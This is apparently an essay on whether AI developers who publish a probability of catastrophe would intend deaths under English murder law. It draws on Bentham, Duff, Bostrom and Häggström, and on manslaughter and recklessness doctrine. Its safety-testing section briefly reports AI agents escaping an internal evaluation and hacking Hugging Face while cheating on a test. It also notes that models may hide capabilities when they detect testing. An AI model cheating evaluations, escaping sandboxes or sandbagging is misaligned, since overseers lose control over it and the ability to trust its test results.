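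An executive's p(doom) limits how likely he can consistently think a catastrophe is if his company succeeds. Suppose he thinks that his company will build superintelligence with probability q, and that it would then cause a catastrophe with probability r. His p(doom) must be at least q × r, so r is at most his p(doom) divided by q. If his p(doom) is 25% and he gives his company a 50% chance of success, r is at most 50%. For r to reach 95% with the same p(doom), he would have to give his company no more than about a 26% chance of success.

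Executives who tell investors that they will soon build superintelligence can't easily claim to be that doubtful. Their confidence made it harder to deny that their own company would cause the deaths, but here it helps them. If they think success is likely and their p(doom) is modest, they must think that people would probably survive that success. The limit is much looser for a company that is far behind. Someone who gives her company a 10% chance of success could have a p(doom) of 25% and still be certain that its superintelligence would kill everyone.

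Shane Legg's old estimate was already conditional on roughly human-level AI, and its upper figure was 50%. Christiano's warning about superintelligence built "without more robust alignment", which Axios quotes, comes closer to a conditional near-certainty. But he is warning of permanent loss of control, after which he says only that most people "could" die. Only a developer who would build superintelligence without waiting for alignment to improve enough is following the plan that he expects to end badly. To foresee deaths as virtually certain, she would also have to share his prediction and be much surer than he is that people would die.

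The engineer whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe also enjoys the money and being around important people. She thinks only that everyone will probably die. Even if she became sure that superintelligence would be lethal, it would still be unclear what counts as success for her, because she is paid whether or not her employer ever builds it.

The Law Commission noticed a similar ambiguity in the word "purpose", which can mean a person's ultimate reason for acting or the immediate result they are trying to cause. In 2005 it removed the word from most of its definition but kept it in the part relevant here, about succeeding in some other result. A court could not look only at ultimate reasons, because the bomber might then say that his purpose was to get money and that blowing up a parcel was just a way to get it. The legal philosopher John Finnis, whose work the Commission summarises, counts everything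 in a person's chosen plan as intended, whether as an end or as a means. The explosion is the bomber's means of getting paid. The engineer's employer pays her to work on superintelligence whether or not the work succeeds, so a working superintelligence may not even be a means in her plan. It is much more likely to be part of the plan of a chief executive who hopes to sell it.

### Whether the developer's aim includes safety

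The developer's main reply is that she isn't trying to build just any superintelligence. She is trying to build a safe one, and if she succeeds, nobody dies. Under the 1993 wording this reply looks very good. The court would assume that she had achieved her purpose, and the catastrophe would disappear. She would then be like the driver who kills only if his plan goes wrong. (Duff's test, which asks whether the result would make her action a failure, is closely related.)

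The Commission wanted its draft to excuse some people in this way. Its main example came from Lord Goff. A father is trapped in the attic of a burning house with his two small daughters, who are too frightened to jump. He throws one to the crowd below because otherwise she will burn, and she dies of her injuries. The Commission thought it contrary to common sense to say he intended her death, even if he knew the fall was virtually certain to kill her. It also described a real oil rig worker who jumped from a burning rig, although he had been taught that hitting the sea from such a height would be like hitting concrete. He survived, and the Commission thought he had not intended to die.

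Smith suggested that perhaps the best answer was to treat the father as having a murderer's intention but excuse him on grounds of necessity. The Commission preferred not to make a jury find that he intended to kill a child he was trying to save.

If any sincere wish can become part of a person's purpose, however, the bomber can also deny intending to harm the crew, by saying that he was trying to destroy the parcel without hurting them. Finnis offers a way to reject this, which is to describe a plan as it appeared in the clear-headed reasoning that made it attractive to the person. The father throws his daughter because the fall gives her some chance of living, whereas the bomber does nothing for the crew's sake and would have sent the same parcel if he had never thought of them.

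If the developer's wish for safety leads her to delay training for more alignment work, and she would abandon the system if that work failed, then safety is part of what she is trying to build. If she would release the same system on the same day anyway, she is trying to build superintelligence and hoping it turns out to be safe.

The reply is harder to accept when she has no plan for making superintelligence safe, and Hubinger says Anthropic has none. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares are harsher, writing that AI leaders cannot offer a plan for success "that is even mildly detailed". But people can aim at things they don't yet know how to achieve. Medical researchers may look for a cure for years before they have a promising drug, and a cure is clearly what they want.

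But those researchers don't give patients a drug they expect to be lethal while they look for a safe one. A developer who followed their example would look for a way to control superintelligence and not build it until she had found one. If she intends to build it first, she needs at least some account of how it will become safe along the way and what would make her stop, because otherwise "safe" describes only the outcome she prefers and not what she is doing.

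A developer who has a 30% chance of building superintelligence, and thinks it 95% likely to kill everyone if built, has a 1.5% chance of building a safe one and a 28.5% chance of killing everyone. The father and the oil rig worker also accepted terrible odds, but their alternative was to burn, whereas she could choose not to build superintelligence. It is hard to believe that a 1.5% chance of success attracts her to the plan, so a jury might suspect that she doesn't believe her own 95% estimate, or that she wants something else, such as money or the thrill of seeing superintelligence exist. Musk once said that even if AI wasn't going to be good, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He thought it would most likely be good, so he lacks the belief that conditional certainty requires, but a wish to see AI happen doesn't depend on its being safe.

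By contrast, the developer who puts the chance of death at 30% can very plausibly say that he is aiming at safe superintelligence, because he thinks that is the most likely result of his work. So the reply is more convincing from developers who don't have conditional certainty than from the few who might.

A developer who expects catastrophe might still say that a rival will build something worse unless she builds hers first. That would make her more like the father, who acts to prevent the death he risks causing. The Commission's 2005 definition would have protected such people by excluding any result that it was the defendant's "specific purpose to avoid". The Commission wanted this exception to be narrow and tested it on *Yip Chiu-Cheung*, in which an undercover officer agreed to carry heroin out of Hong Kong to expose a drugs ring. The Privy Council held that he intended to commit the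 offence despite his good motive. The Commission thought its exception would not change that, because he was not trying to avoid carrying the heroin.

A developer who builds superintelligence to cure disease could not use the exception either, because she is not building it to prevent extinction. One who builds it to stop a rival's deadlier system might be able to. But if she thinks there is a 95% chance that her own system will kill everyone, she could use the exception only if she also believes that the rival's system would be even more dangerous and that building hers will stop it.

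## Why foreseen certainty is treated like purpose

The insurance bomber does not want the crew dead, but if his bomb is reliable, a jury may convict him of murder as if he did. The best justification is that he could not expect to blow up the parcel in flight without killing them, so in choosing the explosion he also chose their deaths. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% has not made that kind of choice, because she expects everyone to survive. The justification is almost as strong when the foreseen chance of death is 95% as when it is 99%, but it starts to weaken at about 90% and is very weak at 60%.

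### Bentham and Sidgwick

Oblique intention was originally much wider than the modern rule. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was among the causes that led the person to act. He called it obliquely intentional if the person had it in mind and it "appeared likely", but the prospect of producing it was not among those causes.

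Bentham's example was the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. In one of Bentham's several versions of the story, Tyrrel aims at the stag and does not want to kill the king, but sees that he is as likely to hit the king as the stag. He shoots anyway and the king dies. Bentham called this death obliquely intentional.

Tyrrel was as likely to kill the king as the stag, and a single arrow would hardly kill both, so the king's chance of dying was at most about 50%. If Tyrrel was a poor shot, it could have been 25%, with a 25% chance of killing the stag and a 50% chance of hitting neither. A developer who puts the chance of killing everyone at 60% therefore has an oblique intention in Bentham's sense, and one who puts it at 25% might. In another version of the example, Tyrrel either never thinks of the king's death or sees no danger of it, and the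 death is unintentional. Bentham didn't discuss a Tyrrel who sees a real danger but thinks he will probably miss the king, which would have been the closest match for the developer at 25%.

When Bentham called a death obliquely intentional, he was also making a milder judgment than a court makes when it convicts someone of murder. He was classifying how a consequence can relate to a person's will. He thought that an intention is, strictly speaking, good or bad only because of its consequences, and that people speak figuratively when they call it good or bad because of its motive. Someone could accept his whole classification and still think Tyrrel deserved a much lighter sentence for a likely death than for one he wanted.

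Nearly a century later, Henry Sidgwick proposed a similar definition in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought it best, in exact moral and legal discussion, to count as intended all the consequences a person foresees "as certain or probable". He admitted that people usually mean desired consequences when they talk about intentions. But he argued that nobody can escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by pleading that they did not want it.

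Sidgwick's reason is true, but it supports a claim about responsibility, and people are responsible for much that they don't intend. A driver who takes a blind corner too fast can't escape responsibility for a crash by saying he hoped to avoid one, even if he thought a crash quite unlikely. If Sidgwick's reason were enough to establish intention, all recklessness would count as intention, and Sidgwick would have had no reason to limit intention to consequences that are at least "probable".

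Sidgwick's better argument, in the same passage, is that we choose the unwanted consequences that come with the results we want. This works very well when the consequences are certain. Someone who buys a house for its garden, knowing that the roof leaks, has chosen a house with a leaking roof. If the surveyor tells her only that the roof will probably leak within a few years, it is more natural to say she took a chance on it. The argument therefore justifies treating the bomber as a killer by choice, but it gives much less support to the word "probable" in Sidgwick's definition.

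### Certainty and control

Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, kept Bentham's term but thought his definition too wide. In a textbook that Duff quotes, Williams wrote that the law also takes a person to intend what he realises will be the "certain or practically certain result" of what he does. He later defended "virtual certainty" on the ground that it starts from a clear idea, certainty, and weakens it only slightly. If a robber drives at a police officer and thinks there is an appreciable possibility that the officer will jump clear, Williams would call this extreme recklessness. In 1978 the Law Commission similarly refused to count results that a person foresees as probable as intended, because this would extend intention into recklessness "and even some way beyond it".

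These are good reasons for keeping intention and recklessness apart, but they don't explain why an unwanted death that someone foresees as certain should be treated like an intended one. H.L.A. Hart's explanation was based on control. Someone who knows that an act will kill can decide whether the victims live or die, just as someone who wants them dead can. Hart thought responsibility depended on this control, whether the deaths were the purpose or an unwelcome by-product. His argument is about what the law may punish and doesn't depend on the ordinary meaning of "intention", so he could still prefer to say that the by-product was caused "knowingly" rather than "intentionally".

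One rough way to measure control (not Hart's own) is to subtract the chance that people die if the person does nothing from the chance that they die if the person acts:

control = P(deaths | she acts) − P(deaths | she does not act)

A bomber with a reliable bomb raises his victims' chance of death by almost 100 percentage points. A developer who gives her system a 25% chance of killing everyone, and sees no other danger, raises it by 25 points by her own estimate. She controls whether everyone is exposed to the risk but has much less control over whether they die. If she thinks the chance would be 30% without her, then by her own estimate her work lowers it by five points.

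Control in this sense falls steadily as the probability falls. Hart's argument therefore supports the rule most strongly at certainty, but does not by itself show where the rule should stop. Control also cannot explain why purpose matters. A distant sniper with a one-in-twenty chance of hitting his victim has very little control over whether the victim dies, yet he plainly intends to kill. The law seems to treat aiming at a death and knowingly deciding that it will happen as equally bad, and the developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% does neither.

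Hart's argument also helps with the father who throws his daughter from a burning attic. *The Definition of Oblique Intention* rejects the Law Commission's proposed exception for someone whose whole purpose is to avoid the result, arguing that the reasons for the doctrine apply to that person too. But one of those reasons, control, applies only weakly to the father. If the girl would have burned to death anyway, his choice made almost no difference to whether she died. The article's objection is stronger against a developer who says she is trying to prevent extinction but could prevent it by stopping her own work.

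### Foreseen but not intended

Some philosophers deny that foresight can ever amount to intention. In 1958 Elizabeth Anscombe attacked Sidgwick's definition for erasing an important moral difference. She imagined a man with a duty to support a child, who might stop because he no longer wants to support the child or because he has gone to prison rather than do something disgraceful. He foresees the loss of support in both cases, so Sidgwick's definition counts it as intended in both, even though he aims at it only in the first.

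John Finnis agrees that a side effect remains a side effect however certain it is, because it plays no part in the plan that made the action attractive. The bomber would still be to blame, because Finnis thinks that some moral and legal rules govern what people intend and others govern the side effects they foresee and to some extent control. Anscombe likewise thought that a person could be a murderer without intending to kill. She thought a careful attack on military targets need not be murder even if it is sure to kill some civilians, but it could be murder if the attackers were unscrupulous about the danger to them.

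Duff's test for whether someone acted with the intention of bringing about an effect is the most usable on this side of the debate. He asks whether they would regard the action as a failure if the effect did not occur. Mrs Hyam's action would have failed if the house had not caught fire, or if the fire had put nobody in danger and so frightened nobody, but not if everyone had escaped unhurt. By this test, she intended the fire, the danger and the fright, but not the deaths, although she foresaw death or injury as likely.

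The test can also separate an intended effect from one that is merely welcome. In another of Duff's examples, a teacher fails an essay because it deserves to fail, and is pleased that the grade will hurt the student. If the student turns out not to mind, the teacher has still given the essay the right grade, so he did not intend to hurt her. Similarly, a developer might build AI for the money and be content for it to replace humanity. His attitude is chilling, but he does not intend the replacement if he would consider the work a complete success with humanity still in place.

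Duff argues that one must apply the test to what the person believed when acting. He is answering the objection that the test might imply that people don't intend the means they use. Suppose a man sends a letter in which he pretends to be a poor widow and asks for money. The recipient sees through it but pays out of kindness. The man got the money without deceiving her, so the deception looks unnecessary to his success. But when he posted the letter, he thought he would get the money only if she believed it, so he intended to deceive her.

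On Duff's test, the developer does not intend the deaths, even when the test takes account of her beliefs. If she releases a system that she is 99% sure will kill everyone, and everyone lives, she will be astonished and very relieved, but she will not have failed at anything she was trying to do. The result would be the same at any probability. The bomber does not intend the crew's deaths either, since he would still collect his insurance money if they parachuted to safety.

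Duff deals with such people by distinguishing results that a person intends from results that the person brings about intentionally, a wider group that includes effects foreseen as morally certain "and perhaps even" as probable. On this view, the bomber kills the crew intentionally without intending their deaths. Duff thinks the two notions come from conflicting moral views of what people are responsible for, and that lawyers have confused themselves by looking for one definition to cover both. Lord Cross had noticed something similar in *Hyam*. He thought an ordinary man might well say that someone who plants a bomb in a crowded street, not caring whether it hurts anyone, injures people intentionally, though a logician might object that the bomber did not, strictly, intend to injure them.

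Williams thought this distinction too subtle for a courtroom, because no judge or juror would see any difference between an intentional killing and an intended one. He was probably right about the words. The underlying distinction is easier to grasp if one category is called "purposely" and the other "knowingly", as in the American code. (Ordinary people do seem to look for a desire as well as a belief: Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea*, report that 81% of students ascribed an intention to someone who had both, against 31% for the belief alone.)

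Beyond the test of failure, Duff gives two conditions for acting because one wants a result. The person would not have acted without that desire and the belief that the action might bring the result about, and would have switched to a much more efficient way of achieving the result if one had been available. Simester, in *Paradigm intention* (1992), also criticizes Duff's account, arguing that such conditions are unsatisfactory and need extensive modification. This dispute matters little for the developer, because any sound account of purpose would find that she does not aim at the deaths. She would build the system more gladly if she thought it harmless, and she would not switch to a more efficient way of killing everyone.

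The table applies these views to the three developers who foresee different chances that their own next system will kill everyone.

| View | What it counts | 25% | 60% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham, oblique intention | Consequences that appeared likely | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Sidgwick, intention | Consequences foreseen as certain or probable | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Williams, oblique intention | Consequences foreseen as certain or practically certain | No | No | Probably |
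| Anscombe and Finnis, intention | Ends and means only | No | No | No |
| Duff, intended result | Effects whose absence would make the action a failure | No | No | No |
| Duff, result brought about intentionally | Also effects foreseen as morally certain, and perhaps as probable | Probably not | Perhaps | Yes |

English law roughly follows Williams, although it leaves the final decision to the jury. Someone who wants the law to cover a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% or 25% can cite Bentham, but also needs to argue for returning to his definition.

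### From 99% down to 25%

Suppose one developer is 99% sure that her system will kill everyone and another is 90% sure that his will. They have the same motives and release similar systems, and the deaths follow. It is hard to believe that only the first is a murderer. There also seems to be no moral gap between 90% and 89%, and repeating such small steps leads to 60% and eventually to 25%.

Lawyers have often noticed that probability has no natural breaks. Hall lists grades running from "less or more likely than not" through "highly probable" and "very highly probable" to "virtually certain", and asks whether there is a point below which foresight is no evidence of intention. Lord Reid, in a civil case quoted by Duff, gave a similar list and thought it neither practicable nor reasonable "to draw a line at extreme probability". This difficulty can support a narrow rule as easily as a wide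 one, since Lord Hailsham used it in *Hyam* to argue against treating foresight of probable consequences as intention.

The series of small steps proves nothing by itself, because the 74 one-percentage-point steps from 99% down to 25% can each be too small to notice and still add up to a very large difference. The same reasoning, started from the bottom, would imply that nobody ever intends a death they merely foresee. A driver who sees a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone does not intend to kill, and neither does one who sees a very slightly higher chance.

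The comparison between 99% and 90% is more troubling because it doesn't depend on a long series of steps. The developer at 90% expects only about 9% fewer deaths than the developer at 99%, but he sees ten times the chance that everyone survives (10% rather than 1%). The chance of survival is more relevant than expected deaths if the rule is about people who have chosen deaths along with whatever else they wanted, because someone who leaves a real chance of survival has not chosen the deaths in quite the same way.

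The usual reply to the continuity argument is that people can hope and work for survival when death is a risk, but not when it is certain. Hope alone can't distinguish the two cases, since the bomber can hope that his reliable bomb will fail, even though he can't sensibly count on it. Once the chance of survival is large enough for a person to plan around, hope can affect what they do.

A developer who puts the chance that everyone will die at 90% might point to the large team she has hired to make the system safe. If her estimate already allows for everything the team is likely to achieve, she can't count its work a second time, and she still thinks that everyone will probably die. The team still matters because its results might give her a reason to stop. If she will release the system whatever the team finds, the chance of survival has very little effect on her decision.

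Lord Hailsham's example of a surgeon supports the reply less than it seems to. He thought it absurd to say that a surgeon intends to kill a patient merely because she knows that the operation will very probably be fatal. He was right, but it would be just as absurd if death were 99% likely, provided that the operation was the patient's only chance. The surgeon operates to save the patient, so the example mostly shows the importance of her aim.

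A better test is a case where the person's aim has nothing to do with whether the victim survives. Suppose a contractor wants to demolish a building on schedule and thinks a man may be asleep inside. If the contractor is 99% sure the man is there, demolishing the building looks like killing him to save time. At 90% it looks nearly the same, and pointing to the remaining 10% sounds like an excuse. At 60% the contractor is behaving monstrously, but it is no longer clear that he has decided to kill. At 25% he thinks the building is probably empty and is gambling with the man's life.

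The continuity argument is therefore strong between 99% and about 90%. The moral difference there is small, and the best defence of the legal line is that the law needs a fairly clear one somewhere. Below about 90% the argument weakens, because survival becomes a result that a person can seriously plan for. At 60% the developer can't honestly say that she expected people to live, so she is much worse than an ordinary risk-taker, but it would be a stretch to say that she had chosen their deaths. Below 50% deaths are no longer the more likely result. By 25% the reply succeeds completely, since the catastrophe will happen only if things go worse than she expects. The exact figures are a matter of judgment, and it would not be an obvious mistake to think the argument weakens at 95% or 85%.

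### When everyone's life is at stake

Another argument is that a lower probability should be enough for intention when more people may die. It seems wrong for the law to demand the same near certainty about the death of one person and the death of eight billion. On this view, foreseeing a 25% chance of extinction might count as intention, even though foreseeing the same chance of a single death would be only recklessness.

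The simplest rule for setting the threshold keeps the number of expected deaths constant. If the threshold for one death is 99%, the threshold for N deaths would be 0.99 ÷ N, or about one in eight billion for eight billion people. A developer who thought her system had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone would then count as intending to kill everyone, which is an unacceptable result.

Counting future generations makes this problem worse. Häggström reports one cautious estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean ten billion expected deaths. Some estimates that assume people will settle other galaxies or live as computer programs are so high that even a 10^−30 chance would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks his chance of setting off a global catastrophe is greater than 10^−30 whenever he crosses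 a street. If expected deaths could turn a risk into an intention, anyone who crosses a street might therefore intend human extinction.

A more moderate version would lower the threshold only a little, or only for extinction. But it is hard to say why the number of victims should affect what a person intends. Suppose a burglar cuts through a gas pipe, thinking there is a 25% chance of an explosion that would kill the one person next door, and a developer foresees a 25% chance of killing everyone. Both are equally confident that nobody will die, and neither wants anyone to. The developer puts everyone's life at risk, so her conduct may be far worse, but she has not chosen the deaths any more than the burglar has.

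Häggström's introductory example supports the same conclusion. A taxi driver offers to jump a gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that a company has an even greater duty of restraint, because it puts far more lives at risk without asking the people affected. That argument is persuasive, but it is about which risks are permissible, and it would work equally well if everyone agreed that the driver did not intend to kill anybody.

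Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, as Häggström recounts, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not completely rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work on it was "highly desirable". Perhaps the physicists should have waited. But it would be bizarre to say that they intended to burn the atmosphere, or that they came any closer to intending it because everyone on Earth would have died.

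The best defence of the stakes argument comes from Duff's wider category. Duff suggests that whether someone brings about an effect intentionally may depend partly on how serious the effect is, what kind of action causes it and whether the person took adequate precautions. On that view, "intentionally" is partly a moral judgment, so extinction could count for more than a single death. Experiments on ordinary judgments give this some support, though it is unclear whether people still treat worse outcomes as more intentional when every outcome being compared involves a death.

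Even if Duff is right about ordinary speech, making the legal test for intention depend on the stakes would be a bad idea. The gravity of the harm already counts in deciding whether a risk was reasonable, and again at sentencing. If it also counted towards intention, a prosecutor could use the same eight billion lives to prove that the developer was unreasonable, that she intended the deaths and that she deserved a longer sentence. Jurors would also no longer be deciding what she had in mind. The reply that gravity increases blame without changing what a person intends therefore holds at every probability.

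### Whether publishing a figure accepts the outcome

The last argument starts from the fact that developers state the risk themselves. Someone who says publicly that her work has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, and keeps doing it, seems to have accepted the catastrophe. Lord Diplock expressed a similar idea in *Hyam*. As Duff quotes him, a person who wants an evil consequence and one who knows that it is likely share a "willingness to produce" it.

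"Accepting" and "willingness" can each mean several things. A developer may accept that the risk exists, which is only a belief. She may accept the risk by deciding to run it. Or she may accept the catastrophe itself, being reconciled to it as part of getting what she wants. Publishing a figure for the risk is good evidence of the belief, and carrying on is good evidence of the decision, but neither shows that she is reconciled to everyone's death. Similarly, a climber who says that a mountain kills one in ten of those who attempt it, and then attempts it, has accepted the risk but usually has not accepted dying there.

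Even accepting the catastrophe would differ from intending it. Roughley's *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* traces the difference to a feature of the decisions that produce the two attitudes. Lord Asquith drew a related distinction in a civil case, where the court had to decide whether a landlord intended to demolish a building or was only contemplating it. She had applied for permission but might not get it. Duff reports Lord Asquith's view that a person who intends a state of affairs does more than contemplate it, and decides to bring it about so far as they can. A developer's published estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe shows that she has contemplated one, but not that she has decided to bring one about.

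Stating a risk can also be a warning. When Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, the natural reading was that he wanted people to take the danger seriously. Someone who was willing to accept that outcome would have had less reason to warn others about it.

A prosecutor might answer that a warning makes most sense when it comes from someone who can't remove the danger. A driver who tells people on the pavement that there is a one-in-four chance he will hit them, and keeps driving at them, deserves little credit for the warning. The chief executive of an AI company is more like this driver than a junior researcher is, because he can cancel a release. This argument shows that a warning doesn't excuse the conduct that follows, but it doesn't show that the warning turns a risk into an intention.

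A developer who publishes a risk estimate also hasn't asked anyone's permission to take the risk. In Häggström's story, the taxi driver asks his passengers before he tries to jump the gap, and they can say no. People who read a developer's estimate in the news can't refuse. Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent can apply to projects that affect everyone, since giving each person a veto would stop nearly all of them, but he thinks AI companies still need democratic consent. A published estimate may help voters decide whether to give it. Until they do, the developer can't treat their silence as agreement, and the lack of consent counts against her when a court asks whether the risk was reasonable.

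The acceptance argument fails because publication changes what other people know, but not the developer's state of mind. Suppose two developers both believe there is a 25% chance of catastrophe. One publishes an essay about it, and the other writes the figure in a diary and tells the public there is nothing to worry about. If publishing proved acceptance, the honest developer would be closer to murder than the one who hid the danger. Developers would also learn to keep their estimates to themselves, which would make it harder for anyone else to protect people.

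To decide whether a developer had accepted the catastrophe, a court would need other evidence. It might ask whether she had ever delayed a release because of the danger, or told colleagues that superintelligence would be worth human extinction. Such evidence could be decisive in legal systems that treat acceptance of a risk as a kind of intention. In an English murder trial, it could make her look much worse, but unless it showed that she wanted the deaths, it could not prove intention if she believed that people would probably live.

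## Recklessness and the categories between it and intention

A developer who releases a system that she thinks has a 25% chance of killing everyone does not intend the deaths under English law, but if people die she could be guilty of manslaughter. Her published estimate shows that she knew of the risk, so her trial would mostly be about her reasons for taking it. In some other countries, she might be guilty of murder on the same facts.

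### The definition in R v G

In August 2000, two boys aged 11 and 12 set light to newspapers behind a shop, pushed them under a wheelie bin and left. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire reached the shop and did about £1 million of damage. The law at the time treated people as reckless if they gave no thought to a risk that an ordinary adult would have found obvious, so the jury convicted both boys of arson. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords quashed the convictions and adopted the modern definition, under which people are reckless only if they were aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, given what they knew.

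This definition has no minimum probability. Someone who fires a rifle across a public road for fun is reckless even if he thinks the chance of hitting anyone is one in a thousand, while a surgeon is not reckless if she offers a dying patient an operation that kills half the time. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% is aware of a risk, as is one who puts it at 60%. The size of the risk matters only to whether it was reasonable to take it.

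The jury uses its own standards to decide what was reasonable, so the developer can't excuse herself by saying she thought a 25% chance of extinction was a reasonable risk to take to cure cancer. But jurors have to apply their standards to the situation as she understood it, and she may have believed things about her rivals that the jurors don't.

### Reckless manslaughter in the 2026 proposals

The usual authority for reckless manslaughter is *R v Lidar* (2000). A man was leaning through the passenger window of Lidar's car and fighting with someone inside when Lidar drove off. The man fell under a wheel and died, and the Court of Appeal upheld Lidar's conviction for manslaughter. Forty years earlier, a jury had convicted Jim Smith of murder on rather similar facts.

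Lawyers still disagree about whether this is a separate category, and the 2026 proposals would settle the matter. In the Law Commission's wording, a person would commit reckless manslaughter if:

- their conduct caused someone's death;
- they were aware of a risk that it would cause death or serious injury;
- running the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances "as they knew or believed them to be".

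The words "or believed" could matter a great deal. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous system because she thinks a less careful company will release a worse one next month. Even if no such company exists, the jury must judge her as if it did, as long as she may really have believed that it did. A sincere but unfounded belief about a competitor could therefore excuse a very large risk. Parliament could require the belief to be reasonable, but that would move the offence some way towards negligence.

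Of the three proposed tiers, only first-degree murder would carry a mandatory life sentence. Second-degree murder and manslaughter would have the same maximum, a discretionary life sentence, so the main difference between them would be the label. In the Law Commission's example of second-degree murder, a man stabs someone in the hand, intending to cause serious injury, and the victim dies. A developer who knowingly ran a 60% risk of killing everyone, and did kill them, would be guilty only of manslaughter. The man would be called a murderer even if the developer got the longer sentence. This is hard to reconcile with fair labelling unless intending any serious injury is worse than taking any risk, however large.

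The other two categories of manslaughter would apply to different developers. The Commission sees gross negligence manslaughter as covering people who culpably failed to notice a danger, such as a developer who was sure that AI was harmless. The prosecution would have to prove that she breached a duty of care to the victims, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death at the time, and that her conduct was "truly exceptionally bad". In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that an obvious risk is one that is already clear and unambiguous, not one that would emerge only on further investigation. A sceptic about AI risk would have a fairly good defence, because she could point to experts who agree with her.

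Unlawful act manslaughter requires the defendant to have been committing some other crime, and building AI is not a crime. That might change if Parliament made it an offence to train a large model without a licence, but the Commission would not let a prosecutor base a manslaughter charge on an offence that requires no proof of fault. A company could be charged with corporate manslaughter, a separate offence that applies only to organisations and that the Commission does not plan to reform.

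### Medical and economic benefits

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, defends running the risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during an operation but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison between AI and Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them, including ageing.

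His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when:

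(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. On these assumptions, developers who put the risk at 10%, 25% and 60% would all be benefiting the average person.

Much of this depends on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a launch that adds only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. If life is no better than before, the acceptable risk falls to 33%, so the developer at 25% passes and the one at 60% fails. Bostrom acknowledges that the average also hides a conflict between age groups. By the same formula, a child with 75 years left who stands to gain 20 more should accept at most about a 21% risk, while an 80-year-old with nine years left could accept 69%.

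Olle Häggström, whose 2025 paper had already called the leading companies' conduct morally impermissible, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, measures their well-being instead of asking what they want, and does not mention consent. Bostrom acknowledges the first limit. He leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a conclusion that powerful people will want to use.

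Häggström's point about what people want is the most relevant to a trial. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. A reader replied that he or she would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%, and Häggström conceded that his evidence about ordinary people was anecdotal. Jurors are ordinary people, and they set the standard of reasonableness. If Häggström is right, the developer will lose this argument in court, whatever the life-expectancy calculation shows.

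The comparison with surgery also overlooks that surgery is acceptable partly because the patient, who may die or be cured, decides whether to have it. Bostrom's model treats eight billion people as one patient. A surgeon who operated on a whole town without asking, because the average resident would live longer, would go to prison even if she had calculated correctly. Häggström wants at least a "solid majority" of the world's population to agree first.

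A prosecutor could reply even more simply that the developer could have waited. If 170,000 people die every day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If she puts the risk at 25% today and a year of further safety work would bring it below about 24.4%, waiting would let more of the people now alive survive to benefit from the new medicine. (Bostrom's models use a higher death rate of one in forty a year, which would require the work to bring the risk down to about 23%.) The medical argument therefore supports an immediate release only if she thinks another year's work would reduce the risk very little.

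Bostrom's more detailed models mostly lead to the same conclusion. Once a company has a system capable enough to launch, its researchers can study that system directly, so he expects safety to improve unusually fast for a while. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His paper offers little support to a developer who thinks the risk is 25% and releases the system as soon as it works.

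Economic benefits are a weaker justification than medical ones. Häggström accepts that a new model may do far more good than the five minutes his taxi driver would save by jumping the bridge. But a delay mostly postpones economic growth, whereas a delayed cure can't help people who die waiting for it. The best economic argument concerns the very poor, since, as Bostrom notes, people who are badly off have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. This is a serious argument, though it would be more persuasive coming from the poor than from an executive whose shares depend on the launch.

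### Safety testing

A developer may say that the risk was reasonable because her company tested the system carefully before releasing it. Häggström sees three problems with this defence. Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that can tell when it is being tested may hide what it can do. Testing also requires the company's own staff to use the model, which may already be dangerous.

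The last problem has already occurred. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, describes how agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an internal evaluation in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. Nobody died, but any developer who now says her internal tests are safe has to explain what she learned from that incident.

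Testing still counts in her favour if it could have changed her decision. A company that has cancelled a release because of a bad result can say that its tests reduce the risk. But a company that releases every model on schedule, whatever the tests find, only learns from them how big a risk it is taking.

### Safer than rivals

The most common justification for taking the risk is that somebody less careful would otherwise build the same thing. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% with the developer's company and 30% without it, the developer is reducing the danger. It can't be unreasonable to take a risk that leaves everyone safer, just as a firefighter may burn a strip of forest to stop a larger fire.

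Joining a race can make it more dangerous. Suppose a rival working alone would build a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a more careful developer expects hers to carry a 20% risk. If she enters and finishes first half the time, the overall risk falls to 25%. But competition may leave both companies less time for safety. If her risk rises to 28% and the rival's to 36%, the overall risk is 32%, which is higher than if she had stayed out. These figures are invented, but they show that being more careful than a rival is not enough to lower the risk, and that she also needs a view about how the rival will respond.

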